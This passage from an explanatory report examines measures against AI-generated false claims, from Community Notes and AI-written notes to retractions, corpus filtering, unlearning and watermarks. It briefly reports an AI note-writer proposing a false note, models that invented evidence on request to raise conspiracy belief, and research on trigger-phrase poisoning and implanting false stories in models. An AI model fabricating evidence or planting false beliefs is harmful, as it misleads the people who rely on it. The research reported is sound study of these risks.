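Something other than the notes, such as a wider change on the platform, probably caused the fall in retweets after the American launch. Misleading tweets with a helpful note had 35.5 per cent fewer retweets after the launch, relative to misleading tweets without one. But tweets that contributors had marked as not misleading, which carried no public note, had 39.5 per cent fewer on the same comparison.

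The fairer comparison is between noted tweets and those marked as not misleading, and it gives a fall of about 17 per cent that isn't statistically significant. The coefficient and its standard error imply a range from a 41 per cent fall to a 17 per cent rise. The 11.4 per cent lifetime fall reported by Slaughter and colleagues is well within that range, so the two papers don't contradict each other. Slaughter and colleagues find a large effect on a post after it receives a note, while the other paper's data are too noisy to detect the much smaller effect on totals.

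Notes have only a small effect on totals because they appear late. In the roll-out data, they took 2.85 days on average to appear in the first phase and 2.23 days in the second, whereas half of a tweet's views typically come within 80 minutes. Chuai and colleagues also attribute the small effect to this delay, but they still found no significant effect when they kept only tweets whose notes appeared within about 14 hours. That subgroup contains a quarter of the noted tweets, so its estimate is probably even less precise and could easily miss a cut of 25 per cent.

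Some of the same researchers later measured the effect on noted posts directly. Miller and colleagues report that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 per cent on average and doubled the odds that their authors deleted them.

*Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that X never shows a note on 91 per cent of the posts for which one is proposed. If the other 9 per cent lose 11.4 per cent of their reposts, and are no more popular than the rest, notes prevent about 1 per cent of reposts across all these posts. Notes can also be scarce when they are most needed. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* describes a finding by Demos that users saw hardly any notes during the British riots of July and August 2024.

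### Notes that AI systems write

AI writers could help with both problems if they propose notes sooner and on more posts. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the American think tank R Street, Purnell (2026) found that AI writers' share of all notes rose from 0.2 per cent in September 2025 to 12.7 per cent in March 2026. Their share of the notes that the public sees is larger, with eight AI accounts writing 50.3 per cent of them in the first three weeks of May 2026, by Indicator's count.

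AI notes also took less of the volunteers' time, with 304 ratings for each note that reached the public, compared with 908 for human notes. Raters found 18.0 per cent of AI notes helpful and 8.9 per cent of human ones.

These comparisons favour the AI writers, because X offers them posts that users have already flagged, while people write notes on any post. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared 1,614 notes that their program wrote between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Of the AI notes, 13.1 per cent reached the public, compared with 18.0 per cent of the human notes. This was partly because people had written first on two-thirds of the posts with both kinds of note, and earlier notes collect more ratings.

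When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in how many would reach the public was not significant. Raters in the political centre scored AI notes about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, and this advantage shrank towards both extremes, especially the right. The advantage was large on health claims and conspiracy theories, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content, possibly because an authoritative source is usually available to rebut a false medical claim but may not exist for those posts.

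Purnell found that half of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes included the complaint that the post needed no note, compared with 42 per cent for human notes. The AI note writers corrected jokes and rhetorical questions. Raters took about as long over AI notes as over human ones, with medians of 6.0 and 6.3 hours, so any gain in speed has to come from proposing the note earlier.

That gain could be large. AI-generated images on X get their first proposed note after a median of about 12 hours. Adding six hours for ratings puts publication at around 18 hours, and notes published at that point prevented about 12 per cent of lifetime reposts in the 2023 data. Miller and colleagues report that half of the posts in X's largest feed of flagged posts enter it within three hours of being posted. A note proposed then could appear after nine hours, early enough to prevent about 25 per cent of reposts.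 This is a projection from two sets of medians, and Miller and colleagues measured notes and their views but not reposts.

X built its notes system so that users could correct posts, but the system now depends heavily on X's own program, the Community Writer, which produces most of the AI notes. In June 2026 the program proposed 41 per cent of all notes and wrote 52 per cent of those that raters found helpful, while using 22 per cent of the ratings. It saves ratings partly by deleting its own notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. DiResta and two colleagues at Indicator report in *Briefing* (2026) that six accounts running this program wrote 55 per cent of all helpful notes in September.

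Relying on one program also matters for errors that begin with AI. The Community Writer searches the web before it drafts a note, so on a post about Lake Orsen it might fetch the same hiking blog as the chatbots. It can decline to write if it finds too little evidence, which would leave the barge story without a note. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a similar obstacle with election rumours. Government websites often block automated visitors, so DiResta's bot had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what officials had already published.

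The second obstacle she describes is getting raters to agree. During the Los Angeles mayoral election, people and AI programs proposed notes on a claim that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt. The state governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement disputed the claim, and fact-checkers quickly wrote about it, but no note passed. The barge story is not political, so a well-sourced note about it should pass more easily.

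### The "No Kings" note

AI-written notes can also introduce errors. In October 2025 the broadcaster MSNBC posted a video of a large crowd at a "No Kings" protest against President Trump in Boston. An AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note claiming that the video dated from 2017, which NewsGuard and the BBC established was false. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that raters never approved the note and that only contributors could see it on X.

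Screenshots of the draft spread anyway. Senator Ted Cruz based a tweet on it and later deleted the tweet. People also accused MSNBC of manipulation. The bot eventually acknowledged its mistake.

The approval rule worked as intended, but it controls only whether X displays a note. Any contributor who sees a draft can post it outside the system and start a cascade, and the draft's format makes it look like a finished correction. A model of AI-written notes therefore needs a small additional source of seeds, equal to the number of false drafts multiplied by the chance that a reader posts one. With about 8,000 AI notes a month early in 2026, even a low error rate produces many false drafts, though NewsGuard's Sofia Rubinson could remember no other case like this one.

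### Exporting the system

Meta ended professional fact-checking in the United States in 2025 and replaced it with its own version of Community Notes. In November 2025 the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, agreed to advise the company on which countries to leave out when it expands the program. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, neither supports nor opposes expansion. The Board accepts that notes could improve online discussion if they come quickly and in sufficient numbers, but has "serious doubts" that they can deal with harmful misinformation, because too few are published and they come too late.

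The Oversight Board advises Meta to leave out countries in a crisis or protracted conflict, those with persistent obstacles to internet access, and those with a history of large disinformation networks. It also advises waiting in repressive countries until Meta can show that it protects contributors' identities. Disinformation networks are a concern because the algorithm relies on agreement between people who usually disagree. That agreement is evidence only if the raters are independent, and someone who controls many accounts can fake both sides. The Board expects AI to make such networks easier to run. It also doubts that a single scale of disagreement can represent a society divided by ethnicity, religion and language at once.

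The opinion draws on research into similar systems because Meta gave the Board only summary figures, in confidence. In June 2026 Meta replied that it would implement the main recommendation "in part" and keep the Board informed of its criteria. The American midterms in November were the first nationwide vote since the change. Mantzarlis (2026) concluded in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* that amateur fact-checkers behave differently from professionals.

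### Labels, prompts and advance warnings

A warning that a claim is false and a label that identifies an image as AI-generated give readers different information. Slaughter and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which fact-checkers' warnings reduced people's self-reported belief in false posts and willingness to share them. An AI label describes only how the content was made, so a true post can carry one too.

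An AI label can be expected to lower trust in everything that carries it. Suppose 40 per cent of readers believe a false AI-made post and 70 per cent believe a true one. If the label lowers both figures by 10 percentage points, fewer people believe the falsehood, but readers are no better at telling the two apart. The label helps only if it lowers belief in the false post more than in the true one. An experiment that labels only false posts can't detect this problem. Experiments need to test true and false posts, with and without the label, and question readers again some weeks later to find out how long any effect lasts.

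X is testing automatic labels that state whether and how AI was used in a post. In *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, Hutchinson (2026) expects that users may be less likely to share a labelled post but gives no measurement. He also warns of false alarms. If X's system were no more accurate than the detectors that Chrysidis and colleagues tested, most labels could be on real photographs. Those labels would reduce the spread of genuine pictures, and AI-made pictures without a label might look more trustworthy than before.

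An accuracy prompt asks people to consider whether something is true before they share it. Pennycook and colleagues presented experimental evidence for such prompts in 2020, using claims about COVID-19. The prompts rely on people knowing enough to spot a falsehood once they stop to think. Most visitors know nothing about Lake Orsen's history, and the barge story is detailed and plausible, so a prompt would probably prevent few reposts. It could do more against an absurd AI-generated video.

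Advance warnings are meant to make people less susceptible before they meet a claim. Chuai and colleagues note that such methods build general resistance but are inadequate against a specific story that suddenly spreads. Guess and colleagues (2020) found that media-literacy training helped people in the United States and India distinguish mainstream from false news. Sirlin and colleagues (2021) linked digital literacy to better judgements of accuracy but not to what people intended to share.

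If a warning fully protects a share v of the people who would otherwise repost, R falls to R × (1 − v). This reduction lasts only as long as the protection does. If 30 per cent of people are protected at first and that share halves every four weeks, only 7.5 per cent are still protected after eight weeks. Lake Orsen also gets new visitors every summer who never saw the warning.

Warnings about specific claims are more practical if someone can predict the claims. DiResta observes that election rumours repeat the same plots, such as dead voters and destroyed ballots. Chatbots' errors can be predicted more directly, because anyone can ask a chatbot a question and check its answer. The council could put the question about swimming to several chatbots each month and publish a warning as soon as a false answer appears.

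### Evidence on AI-generated claims

Few of these results come from AI-generated claims. In the 2023 data, notes cut later reposts by 50.4 per cent on posts with one image and by 38.4 per cent on text-only posts, and notes that flagged altered media had some of the largest effects. Altered media includes ordinary editing, so this is only weak evidence that notes work well on AI-generated pictures. The lower figure for text-only posts suggests that notes would have a smaller effect on a typed story like the one about the barge.

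| Measure | Main evidence | Basis for applying it to AI-generated claims |
|---|---|---|
| Published notes | Reposts fall by 46% after the note | Partly direct, from posts with altered media |
| AI-written notes | Raters slightly prefer them to human notes on the same post | Direct, but little or no advantage on posts about AI content |
| AI labels | Lower engagement on TikTok, in work that Wu and colleagues cite | Direct for engagement, by reasoning for belief |
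| Accuracy prompts | Experiments on COVID-19 claims | Analogy |
| Advance warnings | Media-literacy training | Analogy |
| Account limits, downranking | The formulas above | Analogy |

The analogy between human-written and AI-generated claims is most reliable where the mechanism doesn't depend on who made the claim. For example, a late note appears after most of a post's reposts have already happened, whether a person or a chatbot wrote the post. The analogy is least reliable for measures that depend on readers' judgement, because AI systems can produce fluent, detailed errors about subjects readers can't check.

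### Combining measures

Several weak measures can together have a strong effect, especially when R is high. The table starts from 1,000 seeds and adds four measures in turn, each of which lowers one quantity by 20 per cent. These effect sizes are invented.

| Measures in force | Postings if R starts at 0.5 | Postings if R starts at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Fewer seeds | 1,600 | 8,000 |
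| Also fewer viewers per posting | 1,333 | 2,857 |
| Also a lower chance that each viewer reposts | 1,176 | 1,887 |
| Also fewer susceptible people | 1,075 | 1,484 |

The package removes 46 per cent of postings at R = 0.5 and 85 per cent at R = 0.9. At R = 0.5, even a perfect block on reposting would leave the 1,000 seeds, which are half of the original total. If chatbots keep giving a story to new visitors, a platform can prevent at most the reposts unless it also stops the visitors' own posts.

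The calculation assumes that the measures work independently, but the people who pause at a prompt may be the same people who would have read the note, in which case the second measure adds little. The calculation can also underestimate the combined effect if people need several sources before they share, because removing one source may leave many of them with too few. To test this, a platform could randomly assign areas or groups of connected users to each measure alone and to both together. Assigning users individually would miss part of the effect, because a user who doesn't repost also changes what their followers see.

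## Removing false claims from search results, training data and the published record

Platform measures act on posts, so even if X attached a note to every post about the barge, the hiking blog would still be online, chatbots would fetch it, and the next training corpus might include it. To stop the story outside the platform, someone has to change the blog page, the search results a chatbot draws on, the chatbot's answer, the corpus, or the weights of a model that has already learned the story.

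### What a retraction changes

When a journal retracts a paper, it normally leaves the paper online with a notice. Pages that cite the paper don't change until someone edits them. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, followed 1,181 citations of retracted papers through the edit histories of English Wikipedia. Editors had added 51.5 per cent of them before the retraction and another 20.1 per cent after it without a warning, so 71.6 per cent needed repair. These citations stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years. If editors repaired them at a constant rate, that median would imply a rate of about 1.6 per cent a month, which a modeller could use as a recovery rate for errors of this kind.

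Shi and colleagues counted a citation as repaired only if editors removed it or added a warning to the body of the article. A program called RetractionBot also marks retracted papers in reference lists, and editors repaired marked citations sooner than unmarked ones. They took longer to repair citations of papers with many academic citations, perhaps because they hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative. The retraction itself can also come late, as it did for the *Cureus* paper on bixonimania.

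A language model trains on a retracted paper, on pages that cite it and perhaps on the retraction notice, and it has to connect them to recognise that the paper was retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three models without web access on 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training text ended. Given the title and abstract, GPT OSS 120B identified 18 per cent as retracted, Gemma 3 identified 16 per cent and DeepSeek R1 identified 12 per cent. For 125 of the papers, no model identified the retraction.

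Different models recognised the same retracted papers far more often than chance would predict, so they had probably learned of the same few well-publicised retractions. The reasons they gave for a retraction were usually wrong, even when detailed. They would probably do worse on less famous papers. They rarely made the opposite mistake of calling a valid paper retracted, doing so in about 0.1 per cent of usable answers when they read the full text.

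Thelwall's set of valid papers accidentally included three retracted papers with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. The models identified these correctly in eight of nine answers. Three papers is a very small sample, but the result makes sense because the warning was in the text the models read. A correction to the barge story would therefore work best directly above the story on the hiking blog. If the council publishes it only on its own website, a chatbot that fetches the blog may never retrieve the correction.

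### Retracted papers in AI answers

Chatbots that search the web could check whether a paper has been retracted, but many don't do so reliably. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025, using the ten most cited retracted papers and five recently retracted ones. For each paper, they asked the tools for an overview of the topic, relevant articles, a summary of the paper, and whether and why it had been retracted.

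ChatGPT 5 did best, giving five correct answers for each of eight of the 15 papers. Three tools designed for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did not do this for any paper. Depending on the tool, the overviews for 13 to 53 per cent of the 15 topics included retracted papers without a warning. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several research tools rely on databases that their operators don't regularly update with new retractions.

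The test used only 15 papers, so ChatGPT 5's true success rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 75 per cent, and the ranking of the general-purpose tools is unreliable. The difference between the two kinds of tool is much clearer, as the general-purpose tools got 36 of 90 sets fully correct and the research tools got none of 45. The scoring was strict, and an answer that called a paper "controversial" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong.

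A tool may rarely cite retracted papers because it rarely finds them, rather than because it checks for retractions. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots with one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times and DeepSeek only once. But ChatGPT was also the best at finding the specific paper a question was about, so DeepSeek may have had a low chance of fetching the paper (f in the retrieval model). An auditor should therefore also ask about valid papers, to find out how often each tool finds the right one.

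### Rules on AI-written text

Wikipedia matters more than most sites because chatbots cite it and developers train models on it. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that on 20 March 2026 the volunteer editors of the English edition accepted a rule against using language models "to generate or rewrite article content". The earlier guideline prohibited only generating new articles from scratch, according to Adair (2026) in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Editors may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, if they check the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from other editions under separate guidance. The German-language edition had already voted for a comprehensive ban, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

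English Wikipedia's ban on AI-generated content is hard to enforce from style alone, because some people write like chatbots. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the guideline's warning that sanctions need more evidence than "stylistic or linguistic signs". A high score from an AI detector isn't valid grounds for quick deletion either, as 林 (2026) reports in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*. Volunteers instead check whether the cited sources support the text. In an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*, an AI-written passage cited real documents in German and French, but both were off topic, and the French one was about a different species.

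The preprint server arXiv announced in May 2026 that it would suspend authors for a year if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. 404 Media's examples include references to nonexistent papers and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to make changes. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the suspensions enforce existing policy more consistently and aren't a new rule. After the suspension, many authors will have to submit work that has already passed peer review, typically three papers, before arXiv lifts the restriction.

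The penalty applies to careless authors, but a fluent paper with a false finding and real references would pass. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that detection tools don't stay useful for long, because AI systems change and users adapt to arXiv's checks.

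Journals mostly rely on disclosure. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, does not accept a chatbot as an author and asks people to declare how they used one. According to Thelwall, He and Bu concluded in 2026 that journals' policies had failed to curb the surge in AI-assisted writing. Disclosure is also little help in judging whether a paper's findings are correct.

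### Changing what a chatbot fetches

If nobody can get the blog corrected or removed, the council can publish its own page. The retrieval model gives a rough idea of how much this would help. The table uses the same invented values as the earlier example, in which the chatbot searches 80 per cent of the time and picks five relevant pages at random.

| Pages about the lake | Chance of fetching the blog (f) | Chance of asserting the story (a) | False answers per 1,000 questions |
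|---|---|---|---|
| The blog and four others | 1.00 | 0.30 | 240 |
| Plus one council page that doesn't mention a barge | 0.83 | 0.30 | 200 |
| Plus one council page that denies the story | 0.83 | 0.05 | 33 |
| Plus 20 pages that deny it | 0.20 | 0.05 | 8 |

If a clear contradiction makes the chatbot much less likely to repeat the story, most of the benefit comes from the denial. The assumed fall from 0.30 to 0.05 matters most, and the council could measure it by asking a chatbot the question with and without the council's page among the sources. Full Fact's before-and-after test gives some support to the general idea.

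Search engines and chatbots could also exclude whole sites. The French technology news outlet Next keeps a list of French-language news sites that it judges to be mostly AI-generated. Truong's *IA et faux médias* (2026) reports that the list grew from 1,000 sites in January 2025 to nearly 20,000 in November 2026. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of the French population visiting the 250 most popular of these sites rose from 25 to almost 40 per cent. Next now shares its list with Wikimédia France, which supports Wikipedia's volunteers. According to LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026), more than 30,000 Wikipedia references led to 2,187 of the sites.

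In an earlier round, volunteers checked about 800 listed sites that Wikipedia articles cited and found no false positives. This is good evidence that the listed sites were AI-generated, but the check didn't measure how many such sites are missing from the list, or how many of the 30,000 references support a false statement. Blocking sites may also do little if a claim has other sources, as GDI's test with Claude suggested.

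### Telling the model to use accurate information

A developer can also try to change a model's answers without changing the web pages. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with a language model instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again.

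| Model | Change in belief when arguing for | Change in belief when arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Instructing the model to use accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds but did not significantly affect its ability to argue against a theory. When the model argued for a theory, the share of its checkable claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent. Another AI system with web access checked the claims, so these percentages depend on its accuracy.

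The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8 per cent of the conversations where the model should have supported the theory, it didn't, often because it started listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model argued as instructed but less persuasively. By these figures, each effect accounts for about half of the total reduction.

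Belief still rose by 4.6 points because a model can mislead with true statements. It can select suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two facts side by side to imply a connection. A program that checks one sentence at a time would miss this. For example, an answer about Lake Orsen could correctly state that armies dumped shells in many lakes and that the council bans swimming, and leave the reader to draw the wrong conclusion.

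Corrections worked well in the short term. After arguing for a theory, the model told participants in another session that it had misled them, and it rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. But participants received a detailed correction immediately, whereas someone who hears the barge story from a chatbot may never return to the conversation. Participants were also undecided at the start, so the result may not apply to committed believers.

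The fourth experiment used newer models with their normal safeguards and gave them permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly didn't follow the instruction, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people who talked to it. This suggests that developers can build models that resist such requests, though the other three models didn't resist them.

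In the same experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and estimated how likely they were to share it. Talking to a model that argued against the theory cut the share of people who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Claude and Grok raised that share by less than 9 points when they argued for the theory, and neither increase was statistically significant. In a model of spread, a 20-point rise in belief caused by a chatbot may therefore not add a matching number of seeds. Real posting might differ, since nobody published anything.

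These experiments test whether a model will promote a falsehood on request, whereas the chatbot repeats the barge story without any instruction to mislead. An instruction to be accurate helps only if the model can identify the story as false. Training text contains plenty of rebuttals of well-known conspiracy theories, but the model may have only the blog for Lake Orsen. In that case, the most useful instruction would be to say that it has found a single unconfirmed source.

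### Filtering AI-written text out of a corpus

Detection of AI text is the most influential parameter in Wang's model of contamination. Suppose AI systems wrote 300 pages of a 1,000-page corpus, and a detector catches 85 per cent of those pages (its recall) but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 700 human-written ones. Removing every flagged page would leave 45 AI-written pages and 665 human-written ones, cutting the AI-written share from 30 per cent to about 6 per cent (45/710).

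For a single claim, the number of surviving copies matters more. If the corpus contains 1,000 AI-written copies of the barge story, the same detector leaves 150. In the trigger-phrase experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough, so 150 copies of an uncontradicted story might or might not be enough. The detector would need a recall above 90 per cent to leave fewer than 100.

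The figure of 150 is an average, and it assumes that the detector classifies each copy independently. Pages that copy the blog word for word will all get the same classification, so the filter may remove all of them or none. Most developers also delete duplicate pages, which would remove exact copies but not copies that a chatbot has reworded.

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, repeatedly trained two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on text of mixed origin. They used a detector's confidence, with no cut-off, to decide how likely each passage was to enter the next round of training. This prevented collapse and improved the models when there was enough human text. They measured the quality and variety of the models' text, so the result doesn't establish that the models learned fewer false claims. Han, Liang and colleagues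 (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, propose a filter that keeps errors from accumulating over generations, but they tested it on simulated numbers, not text.

*SynthSentry*, published in September 2026, scores a whole corpus before training. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) measure how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare word sequences run out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. They combine the three measurements into one score,

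s = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

where f is the list of measurements for the corpus, μ is their average in clean human text, and Σ describes how much they vary, and vary together, in clean text. A high score means that the corpus is unlike clean text. This approach needs no examples of AI text and no access to the model that wrote it.

The results come from a very small test. On short artificial corpora with a known AI share, the rank correlation between the score and that share was 0.93. Vocabulary variety alone did better, at 0.97, probably because the researchers generated the contamination from repetitive templates. The method for setting the threshold mattered more. With a simple threshold, the program flagged 21 per cent of clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical text, against a target of 5 per cent. With a threshold based on repeated samples of separate clean text, it flagged between 4.4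 and 6.7 per cent of every type of text. However, all of these "clean" texts except the source code were also generated from templates.

Myakala and colleagues then tested whether removing the most suspicious parts of a corpus that was 70 per cent AI-like text helped a model learn eight invented facts. The model recalled seven or eight of the facts before any filtering, so there was no loss to recover. When the researchers removed 75 per cent of the corpus, the filter began to delete the documents that contained the facts, and recall fell to six facts in one run and five in the other. The experiment therefore shows the risk of removing too much text but provides no evidence that filtering improves accuracy.

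### Why origin and truth need different filters

A filter for AI-written text removes true statements along with false ones, and keeps false statements that people wrote. If people copied the barge story onto some of the pages and the council used a chatbot to draft most of its corrections, the filter would keep those copies and remove most of the corrections.

| Pages | Before filtering | After filtering |
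|---|---|---|
| Barge story, AI-written | 600 | 90 |
| Barge story, written by people | 400 | 380 |
| Correct reason, AI-written | 100 | 15 |
| Correct reason, written by people | 10 | 9.5 |
| Share with the barge story | 90% | 95% |

The filter more than halves the number of copies of the false story but makes the remaining text more one-sided. A model trained on the filtered corpus would be less likely to learn the story, but a model that did learn it would be even less likely to treat it as false.

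Scientific papers are an example of how poorly origin predicts reliability. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that in 2024, 15.8 per cent of retracted papers used at least one of 12 words associated with AI writing in their title or abstract, against 8.1 per cent of published papers. This difference isn't much use for filtering, because excluding every paper with one of these words would remove 262 retracted papers and about 245,700 others, while leaving 1,395 of the 1,657 retracted papers in place. The words are also only a rough sign of AI use, and many authors use AI legitimately to translate their work.

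A truth filter would compare each statement with reliable sources, as the Wikipedia volunteers did with the beetle. This is slow for people, and although a language model could do it quickly, in a data void it would have the same shortage of reliable pages as the chatbots. Developers could use an origin filter to reduce the overall share of AI text, and reserve careful checking for statements that appear on many pages but trace back to a single source.

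### Editing what a model has learned

Once a released model has learned the barge story, retraining it from scratch on a cleaner corpus is very expensive. Kevin Meng and colleagues showed in 2022 that researchers can sometimes find where a network stores a fact and change it. Their method treats part of the network as a lookup table, finds the entry for the subject, and alters it to change the model's answer. Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits often don't carry over to related facts. An edited model might give the correct reason for the swimming ban and still include Lake Orsen in a list of lakes with sunken munitions.

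Unlearning is training that aims to make a model lose particular information. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether the information was gone by retraining models on some of the facts they had unlearned, then asking about the others, which could not be guessed from the first set. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy on the others. Most of the information had therefore remained in the weights, and unlearning had mainly stopped the models from producing it.

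Information removed from a model can also return by accident. Companies often store a model's weights with fewer digits, a step called quantization, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained to forget certain texts while keeping their general abilities retained 21 per cent of the target knowledge on average. After quantization to four bits, they retained 83 per cent, because the rounding erased most of the small changes that unlearning had made to the weights.

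Both experiments tested large sets of information, so neither gives a rate at which a single corrected falsehood returns. They do give modellers reason not to assume that an edit is permanent. Developers should repeat the test after every further round of training or compression. Editing a model also leaves the web unchanged, so a new model trained on the same pages can learn the falsehood again.

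A developer could instead add knowledge, by training the model on thousands of documents about the drinking water. Slocum and colleagues used this method to implant false stories. Training on so many documents would be an expensive way to correct one answer, but it would give the model an explanation to replace the barge.

### Watermarks, credentials and marking rules

Filtering would be easier if AI systems marked their own output. A text watermark does this by slightly changing which words a model chooses. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the model favours one half. Marked text might contain 70 per cent favoured words, compared with about 50 per cent in ordinary text.

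A watermark detector can be more certain about longer text. A 200-word passage with 140 favoured words is almost certainly watermarked, because fewer than one in ten million unmarked passages of that length would contain that many. A 20-word sentence about the barge would contain about 14 favoured words if watermarked, but so would nearly 6 per cent of unmarked sentences of that length, counting those with more than 14. Rewording also weakens the watermark, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can turn it off.

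Content credentials are signed records, attached to a file, of who or what made it and how it was later edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. The record is hard to forge, but it is easily lost because screenshots and retyped chatbot answers don't include it, and some websites remove it on upload.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a way that software can detect. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but a July 2026 amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Separate rules require publishers to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. It is too early to judge how the rules affect the spread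 of false claims.

Even perfect marking would identify only the origin of a text, so the council's AI-drafted correction would carry the same mark as the story it corrects. Marking could still raise the recall of a corpus filter and help researchers count how many seeds of the barge story came from a chatbot.

### Evidence for each measure

In the table, "field" means observation of real websites or services, "experiment" means a controlled test on people or models, and "simulation" means a test on artificial data.

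| Measure | Type of evidence | What it found | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retracting a paper | Field (Wikipedia) and experiment (models) | Faulty citations lasted a median of 3.68 years; offline models recognised 12–18% of retractions | Tests of well-known papers only |
| Putting the warning in the text itself | Experiment | Models noticed it in eight of nine answers | Only three papers |
| Banning unchecked or AI-written text on Wikipedia and arXiv | None | | Effect on the number of false claims |
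| Publishing a correction for chatbots to fetch | Field | Fewer errors after Full Fact's articles | Part of the fall was probably chance |
| Blocking unreliable sites | Experiment | Claude agreed with false claims about as often | Small sample |
| Telling the model to use only accurate arguments | Experiment | Rise in conspiracy belief fell by about two-thirds | Errors the model can't recognise |
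| Correcting people after a misleading conversation | Experiment | Belief fell below its starting level | Whether the effect lasts |
| Weighting training text with a detector | Experiment (small models) | Prevented model collapse | Effect on individual false claims |
| Scoring a corpus with SynthSentry | Experiment on artificial corpora | Ranked corpora by AI share; no gain in accuracy | Real web text |
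| Filtering with contraction conditions | Simulation | Kept errors from accumulating | Any kind of text |
| Unlearning facts | Experiment | Retraining on some facts restored 88% of accuracy | Return rate of a single false claim |
| Watermarks, credentials and EU marking | None | | Effect on the spread of false claims |
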